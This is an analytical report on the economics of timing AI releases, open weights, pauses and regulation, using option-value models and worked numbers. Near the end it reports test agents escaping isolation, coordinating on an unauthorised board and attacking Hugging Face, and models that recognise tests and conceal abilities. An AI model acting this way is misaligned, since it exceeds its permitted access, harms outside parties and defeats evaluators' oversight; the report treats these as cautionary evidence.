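Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models. They make a detailed case for openness. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims about an open model and test it with the same tools an attacker would use. Hospitals and firms can run it on their own machines without sending private data elsewhere, and communities can adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect. Openness also increases competition and makes defenders against cyberattacks less dependent on a few suppliers.

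For this report, the strongest part of this case is that publishing a model gives other people options. A firm that has downloaded a model can keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas Fable 5's customers lost theirs in an evening. The firm can also test an update and go back to the old version if the update is worse, and a researcher can compare a retired model with its successor years later. Publication is irreversible for the publisher, but it lowers the transfer cost for everyone who builds on the model, which an analysis of the publisher's flexibility alone would leave out.

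These options can be valuable enough to change the decision. If they added 3 to the benefit of a safe model in each period, publication would be worth 13 instead of 10 in the safe case. A developer who held would then give up an average of 4.4 instead of 2 in the first period, and L would have to exceed 73 per cent instead of 33 per cent to justify the delay. Under the bad news principle, only what users lose during the delay counts against holding.

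The argument that openness creates options has two limits. First, *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) cites critics who argue that even the most open releases don't put research within everyone's reach, because working with them takes the computing power of a data centre. Tse and colleagues similarly expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. High running costs therefore reduce both the options that openness creates and the danger. Second, anyone who can keep a copy of a useful model can also keep a copy of a harmful one, so the publisher cannot undo the release.

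Tse and colleagues also claim more support than they have. They write that, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states, the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk. The report says this about models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and adds that whether the benefits outweigh the risk depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. The framework covers open models at or near the frontier of capability, which are the most likely to be capable enough to be dangerous.

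Both documents say developers should assess each release before publishing it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers should test what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and proposes that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be.

### Keeping the ability to stop and to restart

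OpenAI could roll back its April update in a day because it had kept the previous version. If it had deleted the old weights, the update would have been hard to reverse. A choice can therefore become irreversible long after an organisation makes it, if the organisation gives up what it would need to reverse it.

Keeping a capacity that may never be needed is worthwhile as long as its yearly cost is less than the expected yearly loss from lacking it. Consider a public office that processes claims with an AI system and keeps a team that can process them by hand. The team costs 1 a year, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the office will have to switch the system off. Without the team, the office would need two years to recruit and train a new one and would lose 20 a year in the meantime. The expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 a year, so the team is worth keeping. If the office could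 rebuild the team in six months, the expected loss would be only 0.5 a year, and the team would cost more than it saved. The office would break even if rebuilding took one year.

The time needed to rebuild the capacity therefore matters as much as the chance of needing it. The ability to notice a problem also matters. The numbers from the release example can be applied to this kind of deployment, with a transfer cost of 5 if there is a fallback and at least 30 if there is not. With testers, the chance of discovering a harm is one half, and without them it is zero. The table gives the value of the best plan in each case.

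| | No testers | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 4 (go ahead now) | 5 (hold) |
| Fallback | 4 (go ahead now) | 6.5 (go ahead now) |

Testers alone add 1, while a fallback alone adds nothing because nobody would know when to use it. Together they add 2.5, and the organisation no longer has to wait. Anyone proposing to cut spending on one should therefore count the lost value of the other.

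Past cases suggest that the time needed to rebuild varies widely. A company that still employs the right people can move quickly. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch by transferring people from other teams. Specialists who have left are harder to replace. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left, OpenAI dissolved the team, and one of the leaders joined Anthropic, so a new budget would not have brought back the same group.

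Public institutions can stay closed for decades. In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions since the 1970s. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still had the legal power to reopen it, but the staff were gone. Congress's audit agency did not set up a dedicated team for similar work until 2019.

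NTIA's 2024 report recommended that the federal government maintain and strengthen its technical, legal and social expertise so that it could judge the evidence on open models and restrict access if necessary, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Without that expertise, the option to restrict access later has no value. Legal powers can be lost even faster than staff. The executive order that commissioned the report also required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about fifteen months after President Biden signed it.

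Manual skills and technical knowledge can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, around the end of the 1980s. When it needed more in the 2000s, the responsible agency no longer knew how to make it, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experienced staff had retired or left. The government's auditors reported in 2009 that the problem had delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by at least a year and cost $69 million. An organisation that replaces its clerks or programmers with an AI system could lose its working knowledge in the same way, since much of it is never written down.

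Of the things a company needs to bring back an old model, the weights are the easiest to keep. A large model fits on a few disks, and in November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Even a small chance of needing an old version would justify the cost of storing it. But the weights are useful only with hardware and software that can still run them, so a company that wants to return to an old model quickly has to maintain those too.

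The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists comparable measures for other emergencies, such as offline backups, stockpiles of medicines, and arrangements that let people take over when an AI system fails. It finds little concrete evidence of how well these measures work against AI-related harms. An organisation can gather some evidence itself by switching its AI system off for a day and doing the work by hand, which would also test its estimate of K.

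### When an alternative is not worth keeping

Research on a rival technology is also a kind of upkeep. In Gans's model, scientists divide their effort between two versions of a technology, either of which may turn out to be harmful. Each success improves a version by one step. The harm, if it is real, offsets the benefit of one to two steps, so society should abandon a harmful version that has advanced one step but keep using one that has advanced two.

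Research can therefore protect society against bad news in two ways. It can improve the lagging version, so that less is lost by switching to it, or it can push the leading version far enough ahead to be worth using despite the harm. Because of the second possibility, Gans finds that it is sometimes better to concentrate research on the leader. The same conclusion follows from the rule for upkeep, because an alternative that nobody would switch to prevents no loss. But it holds only if the harm is worth no more than two steps of progress. Beyond that, no amount of progress in the model would make the harmful version worth keeping, and only a good alternative would help.

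The same reasoning applies to restrictions on AI. A government that closes laboratories or bans a line of research may later find that the danger was smaller than it feared. Chips can do other work in the meantime, though they lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. Trained teams, suppliers and factories are slower to replace. Gans mentions that safety fears after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 halted construction of new American nuclear plants. In 2012 regulators approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first such approval since 1978. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, partly because of a new design and partly because of a lack of firms and workers with recent experience.

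A government could keep a small research programme going under a ban. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that it will want to lift the ban, that it would then lose 10 for every year of rebuilding, and that the programme would shorten the rebuilding from four years to one. The programme saves 0.1 × 30 = 3 a year, so at a cost of 1 a year it is worth having. That holds only if the programme is safe. If the research itself carried a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 300, the expected harm of 3 a year would raise the total cost to 4, and the government should close the programme too.

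## Learning by waiting and learning by use

Research that a government continues under a ban can do harm, but without it the government might never learn that the ban had become unnecessary. Developers and regulators of AI models often face the same difficulty. In the release example so far, the learning chance L has been the same whether or not the weights were public.

That assumption suits learning by waiting, in which information arrives with time, testing or research, without wide use of the technology. In learning by use, information arrives only if people develop the technology further or deploy it. If a harm shows up only in use, a developer who waits gives up the first period's benefits and learns nothing. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite recommendations, mainly because they make different assumptions about how learning happens.

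### Waiting for a disaster that may not come

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy with many sectors. Each sector starts with an old technology, and a planner decides when it should switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The planner is risk neutral, unlike the planner in Jones's models, so none of the caution that follows comes from risk aversion.

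The new technology may have harmful uses that nobody can see yet. If so, they are discovered at a random date, an event Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. From then on, the technology does damage in every sector that uses it, and a more capable technology does more damage. Only some sectors can then return to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that the chatbots harmed students' learning.

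The planner starts with a probability μ that a disaster will happen one day. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each year without a disaster is mildly good news, so the probability falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, the probability μ that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ of 5 per cent a year, so it takes 20 years on average. After ten years without a disaster, μ falls to about 13 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

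Let N and O be a sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and D the yearly damage after a disaster. Before any disaster, the sector should use the new technology if

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − N)/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year by using the new technology. On the right, μλ is the planner's current estimate of the yearly chance of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector then can't go back. The brackets contain the permanent losses of a trapped sector, which are the old technology's output and the damage in excess of the new technology's output. The planner discounts the future at rate ρ, and the old and new technologies improve at rates g_O and g_N. Dividing a yearly amount by the discount rate minus its growth rate gives the present value of receiving it for ever.

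If a sector could always switch back (η = 0), it should adopt the new technology as soon as that technology produces more. The planner waits only because the sector might be unable to switch back, just as the developer in the release example waits only because nobody can recall the weights.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back after a disaster, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The planner discounts at 4 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent, based on a forecast of how much AI and other automation will add to American growth. They set the probability of a disaster at 20 per cent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser kinds of misuse.

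With these numbers, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring the slower-growing technology into every sector and almost 60 years to do so for the faster-growing one. The next table shows the dates found by solving the condition for the sectors with the lowest, middle and highest damage.

| Stage of adoption | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector switches | Year 18 | Year 9 |
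| Half of the sectors have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

In both cases adoption begins slowly and then accelerates. The sectors with the most to lose should adopt only after the chance of a disaster has fallen a long way.

### Why faster progress can slow adoption

One would expect a better technology to spread faster. Here the faster one is ahead for about two decades and then falls behind.

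Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. First, damage grows with the technology's capability, so a sector that cannot switch away from a fast-growing technology suffers damage that also grows fast. For each unit of yearly net damage today, the present value of the loss is 1/0.014, or about 71, at the lower growth rate and 1/0.002, or 500, at the higher one. Second, delay loses a smaller share of the technology's value. A planner who starts using the technology ten years late loses 13 per cent of the present value of its output at the lower growth rate, but only 2 per cent at the higher one, because almost all the value lies far in the future. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption almost stops.

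This result applies only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. Acemoglu and Lensman find that in sectors with smaller damage, faster growth speeds up adoption, although it is still best to adopt gradually.

The result is also sensitive to the discount rate, because the higher growth rate is only 0.2 percentage points below it. If the planner discounted at 5 per cent instead of 4, the faster-growing technology would reach every sector after about 32 years and the slower-growing one after about 36, reversing their original order. Growth close enough to the discount rate still slows adoption, but "almost 60 years" is an illustration, not a forecast for AI.

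Private firms left to themselves would adopt AI too early, because each considers only the damage it would suffer itself. They may even adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that badly damages a democracy, so it would adopt the technology early when it should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a uniform tax on using the technology delays adoption in every sector but can't change the order, while a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can.

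The planner in this model learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They suggest that future work examine experiments in a few sectors.

### Harms that appear only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. A planner chooses what share x of the economy adopts AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x, so the planner learns nothing without adoption and is certain to learn whether AI is harmful with full adoption.

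Gans compares adoption in the first period with what the planner would do with no prospect of learning. In his table, he calls a planner optimistic if they would adopt AI on today's odds and pessimistic if they would not.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Adopt more | Optimistic: adopt less. Pessimistic: adopt more |
| By waiting | No change | Optimistic: adopt less. Pessimistic: no change |

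Waiting makes no difference to a reversible choice, because the news arrives whatever the planner chooses and the planner can act on it later. If adoption is irreversible, the optimistic planner holds back, as in Arrow and Fisher's model and in Acemoglu and Lensman's. The pessimistic planner would hold back even if adoption were reversible.

The case for going ahead is strongest when people learn by use and can withdraw freely. In the release example, a developer who could withdraw the model at no cost and learned only by releasing it would get 10 from a full release, against 2 from holding. Free withdrawal and learning by use also raise the probability of harm above which the developer should stop releasing, from 25 per cent without learning to 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, the first period loses 6 on average, and the knowledge gained is worth 6 in the second. The people harmed in the first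 period are still worse off unless someone compensates them.

When adoption is irreversible, a larger rollout reveals more about a technology but also leaves more people unable to abandon it if it proves harmful. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the plain summary of Gans's paper in *Economic Policy*, goes too far in claiming that there is then "no reason to delay". Gans's table shows that an optimistic planner facing an irreversible choice should adopt less. The published version, Gans (2025), says more carefully that learning by use "generally favours" faster adoption.

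### An irreversible rollout of part of the whole

The release example shows how large such a rollout should be. A developer can't publish weights to a tenth of the world, but can publish only some of the models in a family. A government can move some of its offices to a system they could not later leave. Let x be the share that goes ahead in the first period, and suppose that if the harm is real, it shows up with probability x.

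- The first period is worth 2x on average.
- With probability 0.2x, the model is harmful and the developer finds out. The rest stays private, but the share already released does harm of 30x in the second period. This contributes −6x².
- Otherwise the developer releases everything in the second period. This contributes 8 if the model is safe and −6(1 − x) for a harm that nobody has noticed.

The total is

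2 + 8x − 6x²

At x = 0 this gives 2, the value of holding and learning nothing, and at x = 1 it gives 4, the value of releasing at once. The best share is two thirds, with a value of about 4.67.

For other payoffs, let b be the benefit per period, d the damage if the model is harmful, and μ the probability of harm. Without discounting, Gans's objective is (x + 1)(b − μd) + μx(1 − x)(d − b), and its maximum is at

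x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2μ(d − b))

With b at 10, d at 40 and μ at 0.2, this is again two thirds. The formula printed in the January 2024 draft gives about 0.83, but a rollout of that size is worth only 4.5, so the formula can't be right.

Holding everything back and learning by waiting is worth 2 + 6L. This beats the best partial rollout if L is above 4/9 (44 per cent). When the only alternative was a full release, the threshold was 33 per cent. Testers therefore have to meet a higher standard to justify waiting when a partial rollout is possible.

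A rollout can be worthwhile even when the developer is pessimistic. If the probability of harm is 28 per cent, a developer who can't learn anything more should never release. But releasing 43 per cent and watching the results is worth 0.34 on average, slightly better than not releasing. If the probability of harm is above about 29 per cent, no irreversible rollout is worthwhile for a developer who can learn only by use.

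Most developers can learn both by waiting and by use. Suppose private tests would find a real harm with probability L, and a rollout would separately reveal it with probability x. The next table shows the best share to release in the first period.

| Chance that private tests find a real harm | Best share to release | Value | Value of holding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 4.67 | 2.00 |
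| 25% | 56% | 4.89 | 3.50 |
| 50% | 33% | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| 67% or more | 0% | 6.00 or more | 6.00 or more |

The better the tests, the less the developer should release, but holding everything back is best only if the tests would find at least two thirds of real harms. If they would find half, a partial rollout is worth only a third of a unit more than holding everything back, so a developer who doubted these numbers would lose little by not releasing at all.

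Gans also considers spending on protection, such as better cyber defence or retraining for people who lose their jobs. When adoption is reversible, protection and learning by use are substitutes. If defences halved the harm from a bad release, discovering the harm early would save only half as much, so the planner would have less reason to hurry adoption in order to learn.

### Testing on a small group

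In Gans's model, a trial on 1 per cent of users has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a harm. That seems too pessimistic for many harms, since a drug company doesn't need to treat the whole population to discover a common side effect. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give small trials a more than proportional chance of revealing a harm. In their model, the chance of learning is the ratio of the trial's size to the size that would guarantee an answer, raised to a power below one.

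If that power is one half, and only a full release would guarantee an answer, a trial on 25 per cent of users has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a harm. In the release example, the best irreversible rollout then falls from 67 to 49 per cent, and its value rises to about 5.1. If a trial on 1 per cent of users were certain to reveal any harm, it would be worth 7.96, almost as much as learning the truth without releasing anything. How quickly learning improves with the size of the trial therefore matters more than whether people learn more by waiting or by use.

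Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers and regulators may honestly disagree about the risks. In their model, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. A regulator would normally tax developers for expected harm, but it can't set the right tax because it can't observe what each developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either permits release or requires a trial on a limited group. After a trial, it uses the results to approve a wider release or withdraw the system. In their model, this rule achieves the best outcome even though the regulator doesn't know the developers' beliefs.

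They report that when they first presented the paper, people often doubted that a firm would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite as an example Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, which gave a limited group access to the Claude Mythos model before any wider release. Financial regulators have more experience with such trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on a limited number of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

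A trial can still mislead. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm in the first period can differ at random from long-run harm, so some uncertainty remains even after a successful test. The people in a limited trial may also differ from the public. A trial with selected cyber defence partners can show how well an AI model finds software flaws, but it is unlikely to show what criminals would do with the model.

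Small trials combine some of the advantages of learning by waiting and learning by use, but only if the developer can end them. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments over a pause because they identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. A hosted model suits such trials well because the developer can open it to some users, observe what happens, and publish the weights later or not at all. The trial is reversible, so it avoids the second-period loss of 30x. But a hosted trial cannot reveal harms that depend on people removing the safeguards from a private copy.

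A firm adopting AI faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* shows that a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills it builds are expected to be worth more than it costs. Those skills have to remain useful when the firm changes models. Faster AI progress can then make the pilot more attractive and full deployment less so, because a system installed today may benefit little from later improvements. In one of the paper's illustrative numerical cases, the pilot is worth 0.12, waiting 0.01 and immediate deployment −0.10 when the installed system captures 20 per cent of later progress. If the system captures 80 per cent, immediate deployment is worth 0.36 and is the best choice. The paper's author works at a firm that invests in AI.

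### Learning from the current model or a stronger one

Delay also gives researchers time to make a technology safer. Gan considers when a developer should pause to do this. The scenario covers the 18 months from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In this scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control.

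A month's pause adds safety knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. In the meantime, the current model keeps running and could itself cause a catastrophe. For a short pause, the gain per month is

m × A − w

where m is the proportion by which a month of research reduces later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from the model now running. Danger here is the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe, which can exceed 1, and a total of about 1.39 corresponds to the 75 per cent probability. At the start of the scenario, w is tiny and A is at its largest, so a month saves about 0.12. By month 16, the running model is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that pausing at the usual pace of safety research does more harm than good.

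This favours pausing first, as long as researchers learn as much from early models as from later ones and what they learn stays useful. Gan relaxes both conditions for a 12-month pause in which the computing power for improving models goes to safety research instead.

| Safety research by the end of the scenario | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to begin the pause | Catastrophe if the pause begins at once | Catastrophe if it begins in the best month |
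|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for a stronger model before pausing helps noticeably only if later research is more productive and early knowledge fades. Even when both are true, pausing at month 9 rather than immediately lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points. Gan's figures are judgements, not measurements, but the small gain suggests that a developer unsure when to pause should err towards pausing early.

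A promised ceiling on monthly danger narrows the choice of when to begin a pause. In the table's last case, only a pause that begins between months 13.5 and 15.8 keeps danger within the ceiling of 0.15 a month. If the pause began earlier, much of what researchers learned during it would have faded before the most dangerous models arrived, and if it began later, the danger would already have passed the ceiling.

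For a given productivity of safety research, this gain is entirely postponement value. Quasi-option value arises when the regulator doesn't know how productive the research is and can adjust the length of the pause as results arrive.

### What the evidence shows about AI

In March 2023, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. The proposal covered only training, though Gans describes it as a pause on adoption. People would have kept using GPT-4 and discovering its harms during the pause.

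Waiting alone would have revealed very little during the proposed six-month pause. On Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, six months without a disaster lower the probability of one from 20 per cent to 19.6. The letter's case rested on the work that laboratories would do during the pause. They didn't pause, but some of that work happened anyway. Anthropic published its first policy tying stronger safeguards to more capable models in September 2023, and the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November. A pause might also have produced protocols that every laboratory accepted, which these steps did not. It could not have shown how models not yet trained would behave, although researchers might have developed better ways to test them.

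Experience since then suggests that the answer depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI could estimate before publication how much its open models would help someone make a biological weapon, because testers can measure skill at technical tasks in private. But its evaluations missed that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, which became clear within days of the rollout. In Poland, the apparent loss of skill among doctors using an AI system showed up only after their clinics had adopted it.

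Gans's explanation is that tests before release work well when the laboratory resembles the outside world, as it does for many drugs and building materials, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everybody uses it. In education, a trial might show that AI makes students harder to assess but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. Tests can therefore miss harms or delay a system that would have done no harm.

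These cases make testing look worse than it is, because harms that testers find and fix before release never become public incidents. They still show that L can be high for one harm and close to zero for another in the same model, so a single figure for the quality of a developer's tests would be misleading.

Private testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The AI evaluation organisation METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would be scored.

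OpenAI learned from the incident without a public release, but an outside company bore some of the harm. Holding a model back is therefore not always safe, although the release example gives it a payoff of zero in the first period. If private tests do an average of 1 unit of harm to outsiders, holding is worth 1 + 6L instead of 2 + 6L, and L has to exceed one half instead of one third to justify the delay. But the test also revealed that OpenAI's containment was inadequate, which the company needed to know before giving similar agents to the public. The incident is a stronger argument for isolating tests better than for releasing models earlier.

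A clean test result is also less reassuring if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could fail to notice dangerous abilities before release. If a model conceals half of what the tests would otherwise have found, a 50 per cent chance of learning falls to 25 per cent. In the release example, holding everything is then worth 3.5, less than the 4 from releasing at once, and the best irreversible rollout rises from 33 to 56 per cent.

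A developer shouldn't take that as permission to release more, because discovering that a model behaves differently under test is also evidence that the model is more likely to cause harm. If the discovery raised the probability of harm from 20 to 35 per cent, and the chance of learning stayed at 25 per cent, every plan that involved releasing the model in either period would lose on average. The developer should then keep the weights private until it had tests that the model could not recognise.

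## When waiting is costly or hard to undo

Tests that a model cannot recognise as tests might take years to develop, and a developer who holds the weights for that long loses by waiting. In the release example so far, the main loss from holding has been the benefit people miss in the first period, and the developer could always release later. If the loss is larger, or if the hold may never end, releasing at once can be better even when the tests are perfect.

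### Two limits on a hold

With full learning, holding is worth 8 and releasing now is worth 4. Suppose that holding also has an extra cost c in the first period. This could be the testers' pay, the security needed to prevent theft of the weights, or the damage from a cyberattack that defenders could have stopped with the model. Holding is then worth 8 − c, so the developer should hold only if c is below 4. That threshold equals the real option value, which is the most the developer should give up for the chance to wait.

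A hold can also outlast its purpose. A temporary law may stay in force because nobody wants the blame for repealing it, or a company may lose the team that knew how to launch the model. If a hold becomes permanent with probability q, holding is worth 8 × (1 − q), and the developer should hold only if q is below one half. A permanent hold causes a loss only if the model turns out to be safe, because the developer would keep a harmful model private anyway.

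Weaker tests lower both limits.

| Learning chance | Value of holding | Highest extra cost worth paying | Highest acceptable chance of a permanent hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 75% | 6.5 | 2.5 | 38% |
| 100% | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The two problems also add up. With full learning and an extra cost of 2, the chance of a permanent hold has to be below 25 per cent for waiting to be worthwhile.

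The longer the weights would be in use, the more risk of a permanent hold the developer can accept. If they would be in use for ten periods and the truth came out after the first, releasing now would be worth 20 and holding 72, so the developer could accept up to a 72 per cent chance that the hold became permanent.

The risk that a hold becomes permanent is a reason to release early only for someone who expects a release today to do more good than harm. At a 30 per cent probability of harm, releasing now is worth −4, never releasing is worth 0, and holding with full learning is worth 7 × (1 − q), which is never negative, so holding is better than releasing now however likely the hold is to become permanent. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI comes from different views on whether a release today would do more good than harm.

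### Sunk costs and sunk damage

Climate economists faced the same problem in the 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so Arrow and Fisher's reasoning seemed to favour early cuts in emissions. But a power company that installs filters cannot recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls such spending a sunk cost of the policy and calls the lasting damage it prevents a sunk benefit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores the option value on both sides, so it can recommend acting too early or too late.

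Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton of the pollutant in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2 per cent of the stock decays each year. In ten years, the annual damage per ton will change to $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, adopting the policy now has a net present value of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage rises is worth $87 million more.

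We can split that figure as in the release example. The chance to learn before paying, or quasi-option value, is worth about $250 million, while ten more years of pollution cost about $165 million. If the pollutant decays at only 1 per cent a year, the damage is harder to reverse, and adopting the policy now is better than waiting by $162 million. Delay loses about $330 million, and quasi-option value falls to about $170 million because the policy is valuable enough that bad news about its benefits would matter less.

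Pindyck also varies the uncertainty so that the future damage per ton is either nothing or $40, and waiting is then better by $506 million. The gain comes entirely from the case in which the pollutant proves harmless and spending the $2 billion would have brought no benefit. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", the reverse of Bernanke's bad news principle. A possible catastrophe doesn't change the comparison unless it raises the average damage.

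A policy that society can reverse is easier to justify early. If the government could recover 90 per cent of the cost by dropping the policy after ten years, adopting it now would be better than waiting by $98 million. The two options break even when the government can recover about three-quarters of the cost. The transfer cost K affects a restriction on AI in the same way as a release, so a government needs to know less before making a rule if it would lose less by lifting it.

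Other economists reached mixed results. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed emitting less today to avoid lasting harm against investing less today to avoid wasted equipment. Pindyck summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which faster learning lowers emissions now if the policy has no sunk cost, but can raise or lower them if part of the cost is sunk.

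Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of the conditions of Epstein's theorem, so the theorem cannot show whether the prospect of learning calls for more caution. They then adapted an empirical climate model and concluded that, for most of the values they tried, society should cut emissions less today if it expects better information than if it does not. This contradicted what they thought was a common view among climate policy advisers.

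The size of the uncertainty may also matter. Saphores and Carr found no simple irreversibility effect when environmental uncertainty is small, but concluded that society should curb emissions immediately when the uncertainty is large enough.

These models imply that irreversibility alone cannot settle whether to regulate AI. A rule that makes companies rebuild their systems has sunk costs, and releasing a harmful AI model that nobody can recall does lasting damage. A published AI model also becomes less dangerous as defenders adapt to it, roughly as a pollutant decays. The speed of that adaptation may matter as much as the fact that nobody can delete the copies.

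### The case for not regulating yet

Rinehart (2025) makes an argument of this kind about AI bills in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. In response to the complaint that technology moves faster than law, he argues that lawmakers have a "regulatory real option". They can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are, and a law passed today uses up some of that flexibility.

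The strongest argument for waiting assumes that delay does little harm. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI, and points to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. If a chatbot cheats its users, the authorities can act without a new statute. Pindyck observes that an environmental policy is politically hard to change once it is in place, which is a reason to be careful about passing AI laws too. A badly drafted one could last for years after its faults were widely known.

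The argument is strongest for harms that officials can detect and companies can stop, and many of the bills Rinehart has in mind concern uses of AI with such harms. In the release example, even perfect tests would not justify holding back a hosted model with a transfer cost below 10, and a law that required a hold would usually do more harm than good. Rinehart admits that waiting has a drawback for companies that use AI, because they face legal uncertainty in the meantime. This is one reason large firms sometimes ask for federal rules.

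Rinehart does not discuss the possibility that inaction is also irreversible. A government that waits loses the option to restrict any model published in the meantime, as NTIA did when it chose to monitor open models without restricting them. In the release example, that government is in the same position as the developer who releases now. With full learning, a rule that withheld the weights for one period would be better than no rule unless it cost more than 4 or was more likely than not to become permanent, so anyone who defends waiting to regulate has to estimate that cost and that probability.

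Pindyck says that a new policy is hard to adopt in the first place, which can also make inaction hard to reverse. If a legislature waits for a harm to appear before acting, firms and users may by then depend on the system and oppose any restriction. The option to regulate would then lose value when it was needed.

Rinehart argues that for extreme risks "detection is more important than prevention" and that any rules for speculative risks should be federal. Detection does raise the chance of learning. But it helps only if officials find the danger in time and have the power to act on it, and nobody can respond if the first evidence is a disaster that kills everyone. Governments may also need a new law to get the information, since developers have little reason to report dangerous results voluntarily.

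### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Sometimes the main harm from waiting is that people die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people die every day and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is safe.

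The patient could do better by waiting for a more skilful surgeon. If the wait is too long, however, the disease kills first.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then increases average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent.

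His next model allows delay, during which safety research reduces the risk. Let P be the chance that a launch kills everyone and k the rate at which research reduces it, about 0.105 a year if the risk falls by 10 per cent annually. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). On Bostrom's assumptions, a little more waiting is worthwhile while

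k × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the risk that research removes per year. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, with a small allowance for the life people enjoy while they wait. The best moment to launch is when P has fallen to

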